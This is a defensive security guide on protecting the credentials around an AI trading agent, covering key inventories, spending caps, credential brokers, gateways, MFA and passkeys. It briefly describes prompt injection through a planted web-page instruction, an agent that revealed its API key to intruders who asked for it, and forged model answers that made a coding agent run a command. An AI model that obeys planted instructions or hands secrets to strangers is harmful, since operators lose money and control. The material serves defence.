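# Securing the People, Accounts and Keys Around an AI Agent

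## What an attacker can reach around an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as searching documents, sending email or placing an order for shares. The operator is the person or team that runs the agent and holds its accounts. Each service the agent uses relies on credentials (passwords, keys, tokens and devices that prove identity) to tell the operator's requests from a stranger's. Anyone who copies a credential can usually act as the operator for as long as the service accepts it. An agent's security therefore depends a good deal on ordinary matters such as where the operator keeps the keys, what other software runs on the same computer, and whether someone would give up a password in response to a convincing email.

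### One order, from the login to the broker

The following example is invented, but its parts are ordinary. Two people, Ines and Jonas, run a research and trading agent on a small rented server. The agent reads company filings and news, emails them a summary each morning, and can buy and sell shares in a brokerage account that holds $50,000. They also have a language model key, an AI gateway, three tool servers (for email, document search and trading), and a token for the code-hosting site where they keep the agent's program.

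Suppose Ines changes the agent's instructions on a Monday morning, and an hour later the agent buys some shares. She first logs in to the code-hosting site with her password and a code from her phone. This is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires two or more different kinds of proof. The site then gives her browser an access token, a credential that a service issues after a login or a grant of permission, often with limits on how long it lasts and what it allows. A token that keeps a browser logged in is usually called a session token. The rented server then fetches the new version of the program without anyone entering a password, using the code-hosting token that Jonas stored on it months ago.

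To consult its model, the agent now sends the morning's filings to the gateway, software that stores the keys for model providers and passes requests on to them. The agent identifies itself with a key that the gateway issued. The gateway swaps this for the model key and forwards the request to the provider, the company that runs the model. Both are API keys, secret strings that let a program use a service, usually with no further check of who presents them. The provider checks the model key, runs the model, returns the answer and charges the account. It does not ask for a code from Ines's phone, which would be impractical because the agent may call the model hundreds of times a day while its operators are asleep or at work.

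This time the answer is a request to buy twenty shares. A model only produces text, so another program has to act on the request, in this case the trading tool server. A tool server offers tools that an agent can call, and many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing and calling tools. A tool server on the agent's machine often requires no credential from the agent, while a remote one normally requires a token. The trading server sends the order to the broker with an access token, which the broker had issued when Jonas logged in and allowed the connection. The token is valid and the order looks ordinary, so the broker buys the shares.

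Ines's login was the only time that morning that a person proved their identity. Every later step relied on stored credentials, most of them on one rented server. The programs along the route also install and run a lot of outside code that Ines and Jonas did not write. These dependencies generally have the same rights as the program that runs them, so a tampered library in the gateway could read every key the gateway stores. An attacker who finds no flaw in the software can still try phishing, which means tricking a person into giving an impostor a credential or an approval.

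### Attacks on the model and attacks on the operator

Much of the discussion of agent security concerns the model. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into a web page, email or document that the agent will read, hoping the model will obey them as though they came from the operator. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a browsing agent that reads a planted instruction on a web page and begins to send data out. According to Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks*, the danger grows when an agent has tools to access files, run commands or connect to company systems. These attacks have to pass through the model, however, and a model that recognises the trick can stop them.

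An attacker who targets the operator can bypass the model. Someone who has copied the brokerage token from the rented server can send a sell order straight to the broker. The order never passes through the agent's model, so even a model that had never followed a planted instruction could not stop it. A thief who has the model key can similarly bypass the operator's program by writing new prompts and connecting other tools. If Ines and Jonas have a rule that any order above $2,000 needs their approval, only their own program enforces it, and the thief does not use that program. The provider's safeguards still apply, but a thief with a valid key looks like a customer, and the safeguards mostly govern what the model will do for any customer.

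The provider is also poorly placed to notice the theft. In their work on tracing a harmful agent to the account responsible, Chocron and colleagues describe what the provider can observe. It ties each model call to an account and, they assume, keeps a log of the input, output, time and session for a while. It cannot observe the agent's tools, its surroundings or its actions in the outside world. A thief's calls would therefore appear in the log under the victim's account, and an investigator who used the log to trace an attack would be led to Ines and Jonas, at least at first.

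One incident can involve both kinds of attack. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026), from The Hacker News, reports that a researcher had been running agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. A fault in the app, which the researcher had built largely by prompting an AI, silently disabled the login and left the agents' dashboard open to the internet for several days. The attackers asked an agent for its API key and got it. They also added their own login key to keep access to the server. A more guarded model might have refused to reveal the API key, but it is doubtful that a refusal would have protected it for long, because the attackers could already give orders to an agent on the machine where it was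 stored.

The attackers then ran publicly available models on METR's account for three weeks. The credits they used would have cost about $600,000 if the provider had not donated them. METR did not notice right away because its evaluations normally use many credits and the key had no spending cap. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### What thieves do with stolen AI keys

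Model use costs money, so a working key has resale value. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that sellers in some cases offer AI access at 70% to 90% below standard subscription prices. It traces the supply to fake sign-ups and takeovers of genuine accounts, so a cheap offer doesn't necessarily involve a stolen key. To take over accounts, thieves look for session tokens and API keys in particular. According to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, this is because thieves can often replay them, which means presenting a copy to skip the login. The code from Ines's phone protects her login but does little for the token her browser holds afterwards. Many of these secrets come from infostealers, malware that collects passwords, keys and login sessions from a computer. Criminals sell the stolen data in bundles known as "logs".

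Not all the buyers are experts. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum users asking one another for help with basic set-up. It also describes two sellers, one with keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and another with access to several models. Both were newcomers, but other members soon vouched for them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that a reseller called CloseRouter charged $0.053 per million input tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) for the Chinese model GLM, about 95% less than the official price of $1.12. But anyone can download and run GLM, so the low price alone does not show that the access was stolen.

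Other thieves use the keys to pay for attacks. Pogorelec's article draws on research by the security firm Bitsight, which followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found a seller marketing MONST3R-AI, a tool that searches other people's systems for weaknesses. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, a list of targets and a budget cap, and the owner of the keys pays for the scan. METR's key had no such cap. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight could not verify the number, which came from the seller's own dashboard, but thinks the tool would be effective if even a small share of the findings were accurate. Over the same months, mentions of AI agents, planted instructions and MCP on the forums rose by 67%, though this measures discussion and is weak evidence of how many keys people have lost.

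The most damaging use of a stolen key may be to reach other systems, because keys are often stored together. The gateway in the example holds the model key, and the server under it also holds the code-hosting and brokerage tokens. In October 2026, attackers used an old master key for the gateway LiteLLM to get GitHub tokens and put out a malicious software release, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). An operator can also lose a key without any mistake on their own machines. That month OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, said that a breach of its Console service may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

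### The automated thefts reported in autumn 2026

Several attack campaigns that researchers reported between September and December suggest that obscurity now offers little protection to two people with a rented server. It would protect them better from a thief who had to pick victims by hand, since he might never come across them.

In one case, a group apparently after money used a set of cooperating AI agents to harvest thousands of credentials in under six hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the case on 8 September, and The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) covered it the same day. Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, had observed the theft in the second quarter of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six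 Hours* (2026), and the attacker had routed the activity through somebody else's compromised cloud environment. John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

Google's researchers also followed a group called TeamPCP, which tampers with widely used software packages to plant programs that steal credentials. According to The Hacker News, the group either sells what it steals or works with ransomware and extortion gangs. The person who uses a stolen key may therefore have no connection to the thief, and may use it some time after the theft.

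The largest count comes from *React2Keys*, published by the security firm CloudSEK on 30 November, which reports more than 50,000 credentials stolen from over 19,000 victims, with links to more than 400 organisations. Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, repeated the figures for credentials and organisations a day later. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) describes the 19,000 victims as hosts, meaning individual servers, which would explain why they far outnumber the organisations. It places the main run between 9 and 19 November. CloudSEK recovered the attacker's own log of stolen data, 1.9 million lines long, which is better evidence than a seller's claim, though some of the credentials in it may have expired before anyone tried them.

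The campaign relied on React2Shell, a year-old flaw in software behind many websites, for which a fix already existed. According to CloudSEK's findings, described in IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026), the attacker's program checked the public registers of new website certificates every three minutes, so it could attack a new site within minutes of the site going online. METR suspects that the thieves of its key found the researcher's server through the same kind of register. On a vulnerable machine, the program collected every secret it could reach, including AI keys, database passwords and keys for cryptocurrency exchanges. It estimated how much money each was worth and tested the most valuable first.

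The program tried stolen AI keys at about ten providers. It also took login tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran models on the victims' subscriptions. If a stolen Amazon cloud account did not yet have access to Anthropic's models, a script filled in the application form in the victim's name. The attacker used other stolen cloud accounts to scan for more victims, so some victims paid for that scanning. In one case, the attacker used a single credential to open an organisation's central store of secrets and took everything in it.

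Similar campaigns had been growing for some time. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* describes an earlier one that used the same flaw and had reached at least 766 hosts at the time of the report, about 4% of CloudSEK's figure. In April, The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) examined more than 13,000 files on a server that another attacker had left open. It found that the attacker used two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, daily to fix problems and refine the collection of stolen data.

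IntelFusions reports no preference for any industry or region in the React2Keys campaign. If Ines and Jonas had put a web page for their agent online that November, with the unpatched software and their keys on the same server, the program could have found it without anyone knowing who they were. Installing the patch afterwards would have fixed the vulnerability, but the copied keys would still have worked. The attacker also left a login key on compromised servers, and updating the software does not remove it.

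## Listing the agent's credentials and limiting what each can do

To deal with copied keys after a break-in, the operator has to know which credentials were on the machine and what each one allowed. Two people who set up an agent over several months may not remember all of them, so they should make a list before anything goes wrong. The list will also show which credentials allow more than the agent needs.

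### Making the inventory

The list needs one row per credential, giving its owner, its location, what it permits, when it expires, how to revoke it (make it stop working) and who would notice misuse. Ines and Jonas could start by following one share order from the login to the brokerage, writing down every point where a person or program proves its identity. They should then search the server and both laptops for keys that the order did not use, such as one left over from a test. Finally, they should compare the result with each provider's own list of issued keys, where forgotten ones tend to turn up. The inventory should describe the keys without containing them. Theirs might look like this:

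| Credential | Owner | Location | Permits | Expires | How to revoke | Who would notice misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model key | Jonas | Gateway | Any model call, no cap | Never | Provider's console | Whoever reads the monthly bill |
| Gateway master key | Jonas | File on the server | Changing settings, issuing keys | Never | Gateway settings | Nobody |
| Code-hosting token | Jonas | Server | Reading and changing all their code | In seven months | Site's settings | Ines, if she spots a strange change |
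| Brokerage token | Jonas | Trading tool server | Viewing the account, trading | When Jonas disconnects the agent | Brokerage's settings | Both, from trade confirmations |
| Email token | Ines | Email tool server | Reading and sending her mail | When Ines withdraws it | Email settings | Ines, perhaps |
| Session token | Ines | Her browser | All she can do on the code-hosting site | After two weeks | Signing out everywhere | Ines, from a login alert |

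Jonas owns most of these credentials, so if a key leaks while he is on a plane, Ines may not be able to revoke it. The master key is a bigger risk because it never expires and nobody would notice a stranger using it. An old master key let attackers into LiteLLM's systems in October.

A key's permissions can change even when nobody edits the key. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes nearly 3,000 Google keys, many of which developers had set up years earlier for services such as Maps. Those keys were meant to be public, but when someone switched on the Gemini API in the same Google project, the old key became a working AI credential. One developer reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours after a Gemini key was stolen. Google has since begun to reject unrestricted keys, but operators should still recheck their list of credentials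 whenever they switch on a new service.

According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, an older type of Claude key keeps working after its creator leaves the organisation. Newer keys belong either to a person or to a service account, which is an identity for a program, and stop working when the organisation removes that person or account. An agent running on Jonas's personal key would fail the day he left, so it should have a service account key.

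The last column is often the hardest to fill. Google Cloud emails its spending warnings to billing administrators and project owners, and customers cannot choose other recipients, according to its *Manage spend cap budgets*. In a small team, those warnings may go to a mailbox nobody reads. In July the company also added alerts for unusual daily costs, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts*. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman, who teaches at the security training company SANS, recommends decoy credentials, which are fake keys placed where a thief would look. No legitimate program has a reason to use one, so any attempt is a strong sign of a break-in.

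### Narrow permissions

The rented server only fetches the agent's program from the code-hosting site, so its token needs only read access to that one project. A thief with the present token could change the program, and the server would then fetch and run the thief's version. The email token could allow sending but not reading, and the brokerage token should not allow withdrawals if the brokerage offers that choice.

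Some keys cannot be limited, such as administrator keys for Anthropic's developer console. These have no selectable permissions, and each one works for every function that accepts administrator keys, according to Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key*. A trading agent doesn't need an administrator key, so none should be on the server.

Tool servers need limits too, because many run with all the rights of the agent that starts them. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives each tool server a list of the files, network addresses and secrets it may use, and blocks everything else. The system would stop a maps server from secretly sending its data to a stranger's address, because the server's list would contain only the real maps service. The researchers generated lists automatically from the code of popular servers and sent 96 of them to the developers.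 Those who replied judged 80.9% of the lists correct without changes. The checks added a negligible delay, 0.6 milliseconds on average.

The other fifth is inconvenient because someone has to work out what each program needs. If a program's list is too short, the program fails, possibly weeks later when it first tries something unusual, and it is then tempting to fix the problem by allowing everything.

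### Spending caps

Suppose a thief runs up $2,000 a day on the model key and Ines notices after three days. Without a cap, the loss is $6,000. A monthly cap of $500 would stop the thief after about six hours and limit the loss to $500, even if nobody noticed.

Losses can slightly exceed the cap because providers take time to add up usage. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says the delay is about ten minutes for Gemini and that the customer pays for the excess. Ten minutes would cost about $14 at $2,000 a day, or about $285 at the rate of the $82,000 theft. The caps also reset each month, so a theft that ran past the end of the month could use up two months' caps and cost $1,000.

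Operators should check that a spending "limit" blocks requests once it is reached. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a message but lets requests continue, from a hard limit, which the customer has to switch on. OpenAI's project budgets were once only alerts, as a user complained in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, so older advice about them may be wrong.

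The drawback is that a cap stops the agent as well as the thief. Ines and Jonas could do without a morning summary, but an agent that holds shares and cannot consult its model is a more serious problem. They would be tempted to lift the cap at once, which is risky on Google Cloud. If they lifted it by hand without also raising the amount, it would not trigger again that month, and a thief who still had the key could spend without limit. Caps also protect heavy users less, because these users have to set them above their normal spending. A cap of $500, for example, would hardly have been enough for METR's work.

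### Address restrictions and separate keys

A model provider can refuse requests from network addresses that the customer has not approved. With this setting on, a thief who copies the model key and tries it from an unapproved address gets an error. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* explains that the check applies even to requests with a valid key, but not to logins on the website where customers manage their keys. Someone who stole Jonas's login could therefore still get into that website.

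This limit suits a rented server with a fixed address. It is awkward when Ines wants to test the agent from a laptop on a train, and a change can take up to 15 minutes to take effect. It also doesn't stop a thief who sends requests from the server itself. The React2Keys attacker left a login key on compromised machines and could have done this.

Giving each agent its own key makes the other limits more precise. If Ines and Jonas add a second agent that only writes summaries, they can cap its key at $50 and revoke it without stopping the trading. The usage records also show which agent's key a thief is using. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* recommends a dedicated identity for each application. Separate keys make the inventory longer and require some extra setup, because they do not always come with separate caps. Anthropic's *Workspaces* describes monthly limits for each workspace,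 a division of the customer's account, so two agents need two workspaces to have separate caps. OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, offers a blocking limit on each key.

Google's *Using Gemini API keys* describes a new type of key that belongs to a service account and works only for Gemini by default. Google set September 2026 as the date for refusing the old type. In late 2026 the three large providers offered the following:

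| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit with its own monthly cap | Workspace | Project | One service in one project |
| Address restrictions | Yes | Yes, up to 50 addresses or ranges | Yes |
| Identity for a single agent | Service account | Service account | Service account |

### Short-lived tokens and scheduled rotation

Anthropic and OpenAI also support workload identity federation, which lets an operator avoid storing a model key. The agent's server gets a signed statement of its identity from a service that can already identify it, usually one run by the cloud company that hosts it. The server sends the statement to the model provider, which checks the signature, compares the details with the operator's rules, and returns a short-lived access token. The agent's software repeats the exchange before the token expires. According to Anthropic's *Workload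 Identity Federation*, an access token for Claude can last from 60 seconds to 24 hours, with a default of one hour.

Shorter credential lifetimes reduce the loss from a leak. A credential that leaks at a random moment has, on average, half its life left, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. If a thief spent $2,000 a day, with no cap and nobody watching, the average loss would be $90,000 with the key and about $42 with the token. A random moment is a fair assumption for a server break-in, but it underestimates the loss when someone pastes a key into public code on its first day, because nearly all of its 90 days are left.

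Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one and revoking the old one. If Ines and Jonas rotated the model key every 30 days, a thief could use a stolen key for 15 days on average instead of 45. That helps if the thief sells the key, because it may no longer work when the buyer tries it. It does little against a thief who uses the key within minutes, as a program that tests stolen keys automatically could, because the date of the next rotation has nothing to do with the date of the theft. For the thief who ran up $82,000 in 48 hours, a 90-day rotation would have fallen within those two days about one time in 45, and a 30-day rotation about one time in 15. Even daily rotation would have left the thief 12 hours on average, enough to run up about $20,000 at that rate.

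Short-lived tokens have the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the brokerage token lasted an hour and a thief needed ten minutes to sell the shares, a token copied at a random moment would stay valid long enough five times out of six. A thief who keeps control of the server can also request new tokens, just as the agent does.

The large cloud companies supply signed identity statements, but a small rented server may not have such a service, so Ines and Jonas might have to move the agent. Anthropic warns that the method is only as strong as the service that signs the statements. If the server stores a permanent cloud password that can request these statements, the thief will take that password. Anthropic's software also uses an ordinary API key instead of the new method if it finds one, so an operator can set up the new method, see the agent running normally and not realise that it still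 depends on the old key.

If moving is too much trouble, an ordinary key with an expiry date is a reasonable second best. Anthropic offers lifetimes from three hours to 30 days, a custom lifetime, or no expiry date. It emails the creator of a 30-day key a week before it expires. If the creator misses that email, the agent will stop working when the key expires.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate process that keeps the key away from the agent. It runs outside the agent's container, the closed-off part of the computer where the agent works. The agent sends its request without a key, or with a meaningless placeholder. The broker checks that the destination is on its list, adds the real key and forwards the request. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for its coding agent, and Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a ready-made version. If METR's agent had been set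 up this way, the attackers who asked it for its API key would have received only a placeholder.

A credential broker takes some work to set up. Agents normally encrypt their requests, so the broker has to decrypt each one to add the key, and the operator has to install a certificate that makes the agent's programs accept this. Some programs ignore the setting that sends their traffic through the broker. For trading, it is easier to run the trading tool server outside the agent's container, so that the agent calls the tool but never handles the brokerage token. Docker normally keeps keys in the computer's protected password store, but a small rented server is likely to lack one. Without one, Docker puts the keys in an ordinary file, and any program with access to the file can read them.

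A credential broker stops an attacker from copying the key but does not by itself stop them from misusing the agent's permissions. ZenML's *Credential proxy* says that its example broker adds the key to every request to a permitted service, regardless of what the request would do. An attacker who controls the agent's container can therefore send an order to sell all the shares, and the credential broker will add the key that makes the order valid to the brokerage. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system, since access control cannot prevent harmful use of permitted actions.

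Ines and Jonas can reduce the damage by giving the credential broker stricter rules, such as a list of the exact requests it will forward. The broker would also be a better place to enforce their rule that orders above $2,000 need approval, because an attacker in the agent's container could not switch the rule off. The attacker could still trade almost the whole $50,000 by placing 26 orders of $1,900, so Ines and Jonas would also need a limit on the daily total. None of these rules help if the attacker controls the machine that runs the broker, because the attacker can then copy the keys.

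In an early draft of a standard, Hartman proposes a more elaborate design. One part decides whether to allow a request but has no access to the keys, while another holds the keys and acts only on a signed approval. In his example, the agent gets a token that can read one set of data for 60 seconds, and the riskiest actions wait for a person to approve them. An attacker who took over the agent would find only one token about to expire, but could ask for another, and a request that resembled the agent's usual work might well succeed.

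### How a gateway concentrates the risk

An AI gateway is in effect a credential broker for model keys, and its main advantage is leaving fewer places to guard. A company might run five agents on five machines, each holding copies of the same five provider keys. If each machine independently has a 2% chance of a break-in during the year, the chance of at least one break-in, which would expose all the keys, is almost 10%. Moving the keys to a gateway with the same 2% risk lowers the chance of losing them all to 2%. The agents then hold only gateway keys, which the company can cap and revoke individually.

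If each machine had held only one provider key, a break-in at one machine would have exposed one key, compared with five at the gateway. A gateway is also a more attractive target than an ordinary server, so its risk may well be above 2%. Hartman reports that when the group TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM in March 2026, the theft of keys and passwords affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities.

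The loss can extend beyond model keys. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes flaws, since fixed, that let an ordinary user take over the gateway. The intruder could get every provider key, the database password, the conversations passing through and, if the gateway also handled tools, the tokens for those tools. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the key that decrypts them is on the same machine. An intruder could also alter the model's answers before they reach the agent. In a demonstration, Obsidian Security replaced an answer with a forged command, and a coding agent ran it on the developer's computer. An attacker could forge a share order in the same way, and the trading server would treat it as the model's request.

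Ines and Jonas have one agent and one model provider, so a gateway on the same server as everything else brings them little benefit. It also adds more outside code to the machine that holds the brokerage token. They could replace the gateway with a small credential broker, or move it to a second server and store only the model key there.

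## Choosing a login method: codes, prompts and passkeys

Caps and address restrictions protect Ines and Jonas against a thief who has only a key. But someone who can log in to the model provider's website as Jonas can raise the cap, switch off the address check and issue new keys. The brokerage and the code-hosting site pose the same problem, because a login there usually allows more than any token the agent holds. How hard it is to log in as Jonas depends on the kind of proof each site requires.

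### Passwords, codes and prompts

More than 97% of identity attacks are attempts to guess passwords, either by trying many on one account or a few common ones on many accounts, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. A long random password defeats both methods. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on logins, requires at least 15 characters where a password is the only proof of identity. Length does not help if Jonas types the password into a fake site or an infostealer copies it. Guessing leaves a run of failed logins in the account's records, while the use of a stolen password leaves a single successful login, typically from a device Jonas has never used.

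A text-message code stops a thief who has only the password. However, the thief may persuade the phone company to move Jonas's number to another SIM card and then receive his codes. NIST advises sites to consider signs of a recent SIM change before texting a code. It also classes codes sent over the phone network as "restricted", so a site using them must offer an alternative and plan for their replacement. After a number takeover, the records contain a correct code from an unfamiliar device, and Jonas's phone has probably lost its signal.

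An authenticator app calculates its codes from a secret stored on the phone, usually combined with the time. The codes aren't sent over the phone network, so a thief who takes over the phone number doesn't receive them. But a code still works for anyone who enters it in time, and a stolen code again appears in the records as a correct code from an unfamiliar device.

With a push prompt, the site sends a notification to Jonas's phone and he taps to approve the login. A thief who has the password can trigger prompts repeatedly until Jonas approves one to make them stop. The records then contain a series of refused or unanswered prompts followed by an approval. Number matching makes this harder because Jonas has to type a number from the login page into his phone. If the thief started the login, the number is on the thief's screen, so the thief would have to contact Jonas and talk him into entering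 it. NIST no longer accepts prompts that ask people to compare two numbers and tap to approve, because people tend to approve without comparing. Choosing the right number from a short list is not enough either, since the user might guess it.

### How a fake login page captures a session

Codes and prompts have a common weakness, which is that a person can give a valid response to the wrong site. Adversary-in-the-middle phishing relies on this. Suppose Ines follows a link to a copy of the code-hosting site:

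1. The link leads to the attacker's server, at an address that resembles the real one. The server fetches the real login page and passes it on, so the page looks right. The browser displays a padlock because the attacker has a valid certificate for the lookalike address.
2. Ines enters her password. The server forwards it to the real site, which accepts it and asks for a second proof.
3. The request appears in Ines's browser, and she types in the code from her phone. With number matching, she would see the real site's number on the fake page and enter it in her phone.
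4. The server forwards the code within seconds, while it is still valid, and the real site accepts it.
5. The real site issues a session token to whatever completed the login. That was the attacker's server, which keeps a copy.
6. The attacker loads the token into a browser and is logged in as Ines, with no further request for a code.

Criminals can rent this as a service. IntelFusions' *Phishing service switches off security keys to beat MFA* (2026) describes BigBear 2.0, which targets Microsoft 365 accounts and had at least five customers. CloudSEK got into its control panel in June and found 4,148 session tokens, 1,032 passwords and 474 logins in which the service had fully defeated MFA. The service routed its traffic through a home internet connection in the victim's country, so blocking foreign logins would not have stopped it. AI accounts can be the bait. A Claude-themed campaign that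 Microsoft saw in April probably ended in a relayed login page.

A break-in of this kind leaves few obvious traces. Microsoft (2026) published a minute-by-minute log of one in September. At the start, the site asked for a second proof of identity, which Microsoft's records list as error 50074. A minute later, the log shows a successful MFA check, error 50140 (the prompt to stay signed in) and a working session. Both error codes also appear in legitimate logins. The intruder reached the account's security settings by the third minute and began requesting files and mail in the eleventh.

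An operator who searches only for failed logins would therefore miss the attack. More useful signs are an unfamiliar device, a session that opens many applications within minutes, and a login method the owner did not add. In one record Microsoft published, the attacker added a code generator to the account less than three minutes after the victim's phone last confirmed a login.

### How a passkey answers only the real site

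A passkey replaces the code with a digital signature that the user cannot give to the wrong site. When Ines creates a passkey for the code-hosting site, her device generates a pair of linked keys. The private key signs messages and normally stays on her devices. The site receives the public key, which can check signatures but not make them. The device also stores the site's address with the passkey.

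At each login, the site sends a challenge, a random value it has not used before. The browser asks Ines's device for a passkey belonging to the address the browser is connected to. Ines unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge together with details that include the address. The site checks the signature with the public key. It then starts a session, as *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) describes.

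If Ines is on a lookalike site, the browser searches for a passkey that belongs to the lookalike address and finds none, even if she never notices that the address is wrong. The attacker can forward the real site's challenge but gets no signature back. A signature that Ines made last week won't work either, because today's challenge is different. A security key is a small device that stores passkeys and signs with them, usually connecting over USB or by touching a phone.

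NIST calls this property phishing resistance. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, its 2025 standard (SP 800-63B-4) by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, defines it as a login protocol's ability to keep secrets and valid responses from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. Passwords and codes don't meet this definition, and neither do push prompts, even with number matching. The standard accepts two methods that do. Passkeys tie the response to the site's name, while some government smart cards tie it to one particular encrypted connection. The second method is safer because it works even if an attacker obtains a fraudulent certificate for the real address.

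Berladskyy and Aßmuth reviewed known attacks on passkeys, added some of their own, and concluded that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true". In one attack from their review, the attacker relays a genuine challenge for the user to sign. This would work against an ordinary login only if the attacker got around the browser's address check, perhaps with malware on the user's computer.

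| Method | Stops | Does not stop | Sign of failure in the login records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password alone | Guessing, if long and random | Phishing, leaks, infostealers | Successful login from a new device |
| Text-message code | Thief with only the password | Relayed login, number takeover | Correct code from a new device |
| App code | Thief with only the password, number takeover | Relayed login | Correct code from a new device |
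| Push prompt, tap to approve | Thief with only the password, if the user refuses | Repeated prompts, relayed login | Refused prompts, then an approval |
| Push prompt with number matching | Most repeated-prompt attacks | Relayed login, persuasive caller | One approval, for a new device |
| Passkey or security key | Guessing, leaked passwords, relayed login | Stolen session, weaker fallback, approval of an attacker's device | Login by another method, or an unfamiliar device or app |

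### What the studies measured

The most detailed comparison is now old. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied attempts to hijack Google accounts between February and May 2018. They identified the hijackers from separate evidence, then checked how often each one passed the extra challenge that Google had set. The data covered 300,000 challenges to automated programs, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who had picked out particular victims. These are the shares of attempts that failed:

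| Challenge | Automated | Phishing | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| App code | 100% | 94% | Too few cases |
| Push prompt | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | Too few cases |

Security keys' 100% score against phishing has a margin of error of 28 percentage points, so it is also consistent with a true rate of 72%. The case for security keys therefore depends more on how they work than on this figure. Both targeted attacks on accounts with keys failed, which is encouraging, but two attacks are too few to settle anything. The margin for app codes was also wide, at 7 points, so the study does not show that they are worse than text messages.

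Doerfler and colleagues suggest that prompts did better than text messages because a prompt showed the device and location of the login, which could alert the victim. That advantage is probably smaller now that a service like BigBear can make a login appear to come from the victim's area. The researchers also counted an attack as prevented if the hijacker skipped the challenge, as phishers did with 45% of the prompts. Some of those hijackers may have skipped it because they had no tool for relaying a login, but criminals can now rent one.

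Microsoft's much-quoted figure of a 99% reduction in break-ins comes from *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), which examined business accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists confirmed 1,525 break-ins on accounts with MFA and 15,195 on accounts without it. The researchers could not review every account, so they estimated what share of all break-ins the specialists had caught and multiplied the counts by about 39 for accounts with MFA and 466 for those without. The estimated break-in rates were 0.0079% with MFA and 1.0071% without, a reduction of 99.22%.

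The estimated reduction depends heavily on the scaling. If the researchers had used the same multiplier for both groups, it would have been about 91%. Organisations that require MFA may also be more careful in other ways, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. Even so, a 91% reduction would justify the trouble of entering a code.

A second part of the study avoids the scaling. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with MFA on which attackers had tried a leaked password. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks, which leaves about 113 break-ins. It failed in 1.66% of cases with text messages, 0.99% with app codes and 0.97% with app notifications. Moving from text messages to an app would have prevented about two in five of the text-message failures. The study has no separate figure for passkeys.

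More recent numbers are less detailed. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), which summarises a report on the year to June 2025, again states that MFA can block over 99% of identity attacks. But if 97% of those attacks are password guessing, a method that stopped only guessing would block 97% of them. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a method resists a relayed login.

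*Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation* (2025) reports a 12-week trial of passkeys in which 1,200 users had no observed account takeovers. At Microsoft's 2022 rates, such a group would average six or seven takeovers without MFA but only about 0.05 with ordinary MFA, so the result cannot show that passkeys are safer than codes. The trial is better evidence on convenience. Passkey users logged in at the first attempt 98% of the time, the same as with passwords, and help-desk requests fell from 12.8 to 0.6 per 100 users a week.

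### Ways around a passkey

The simplest way around a passkey is to make the victim use another login method. According to IntelFusions, BigBear's fake pages made the browser appear unable to use security keys, so the victim had to choose a weaker method, such as a code, which the service could relay. An operator who adds a passkey should therefore also remove the weaker methods, though some sites do not allow this. In 2018, Google did not let someone who had failed a challenge move on to a weaker class of challenge, but many sites offer anyone a link to "try another way".

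Account recovery is a fallback as well. If the brokerage sends a reset link to Jonas's email address, a thief who controls his mailbox may be able to get in without the passkey. Help-desk staff who reset logins over the phone create a similar risk.

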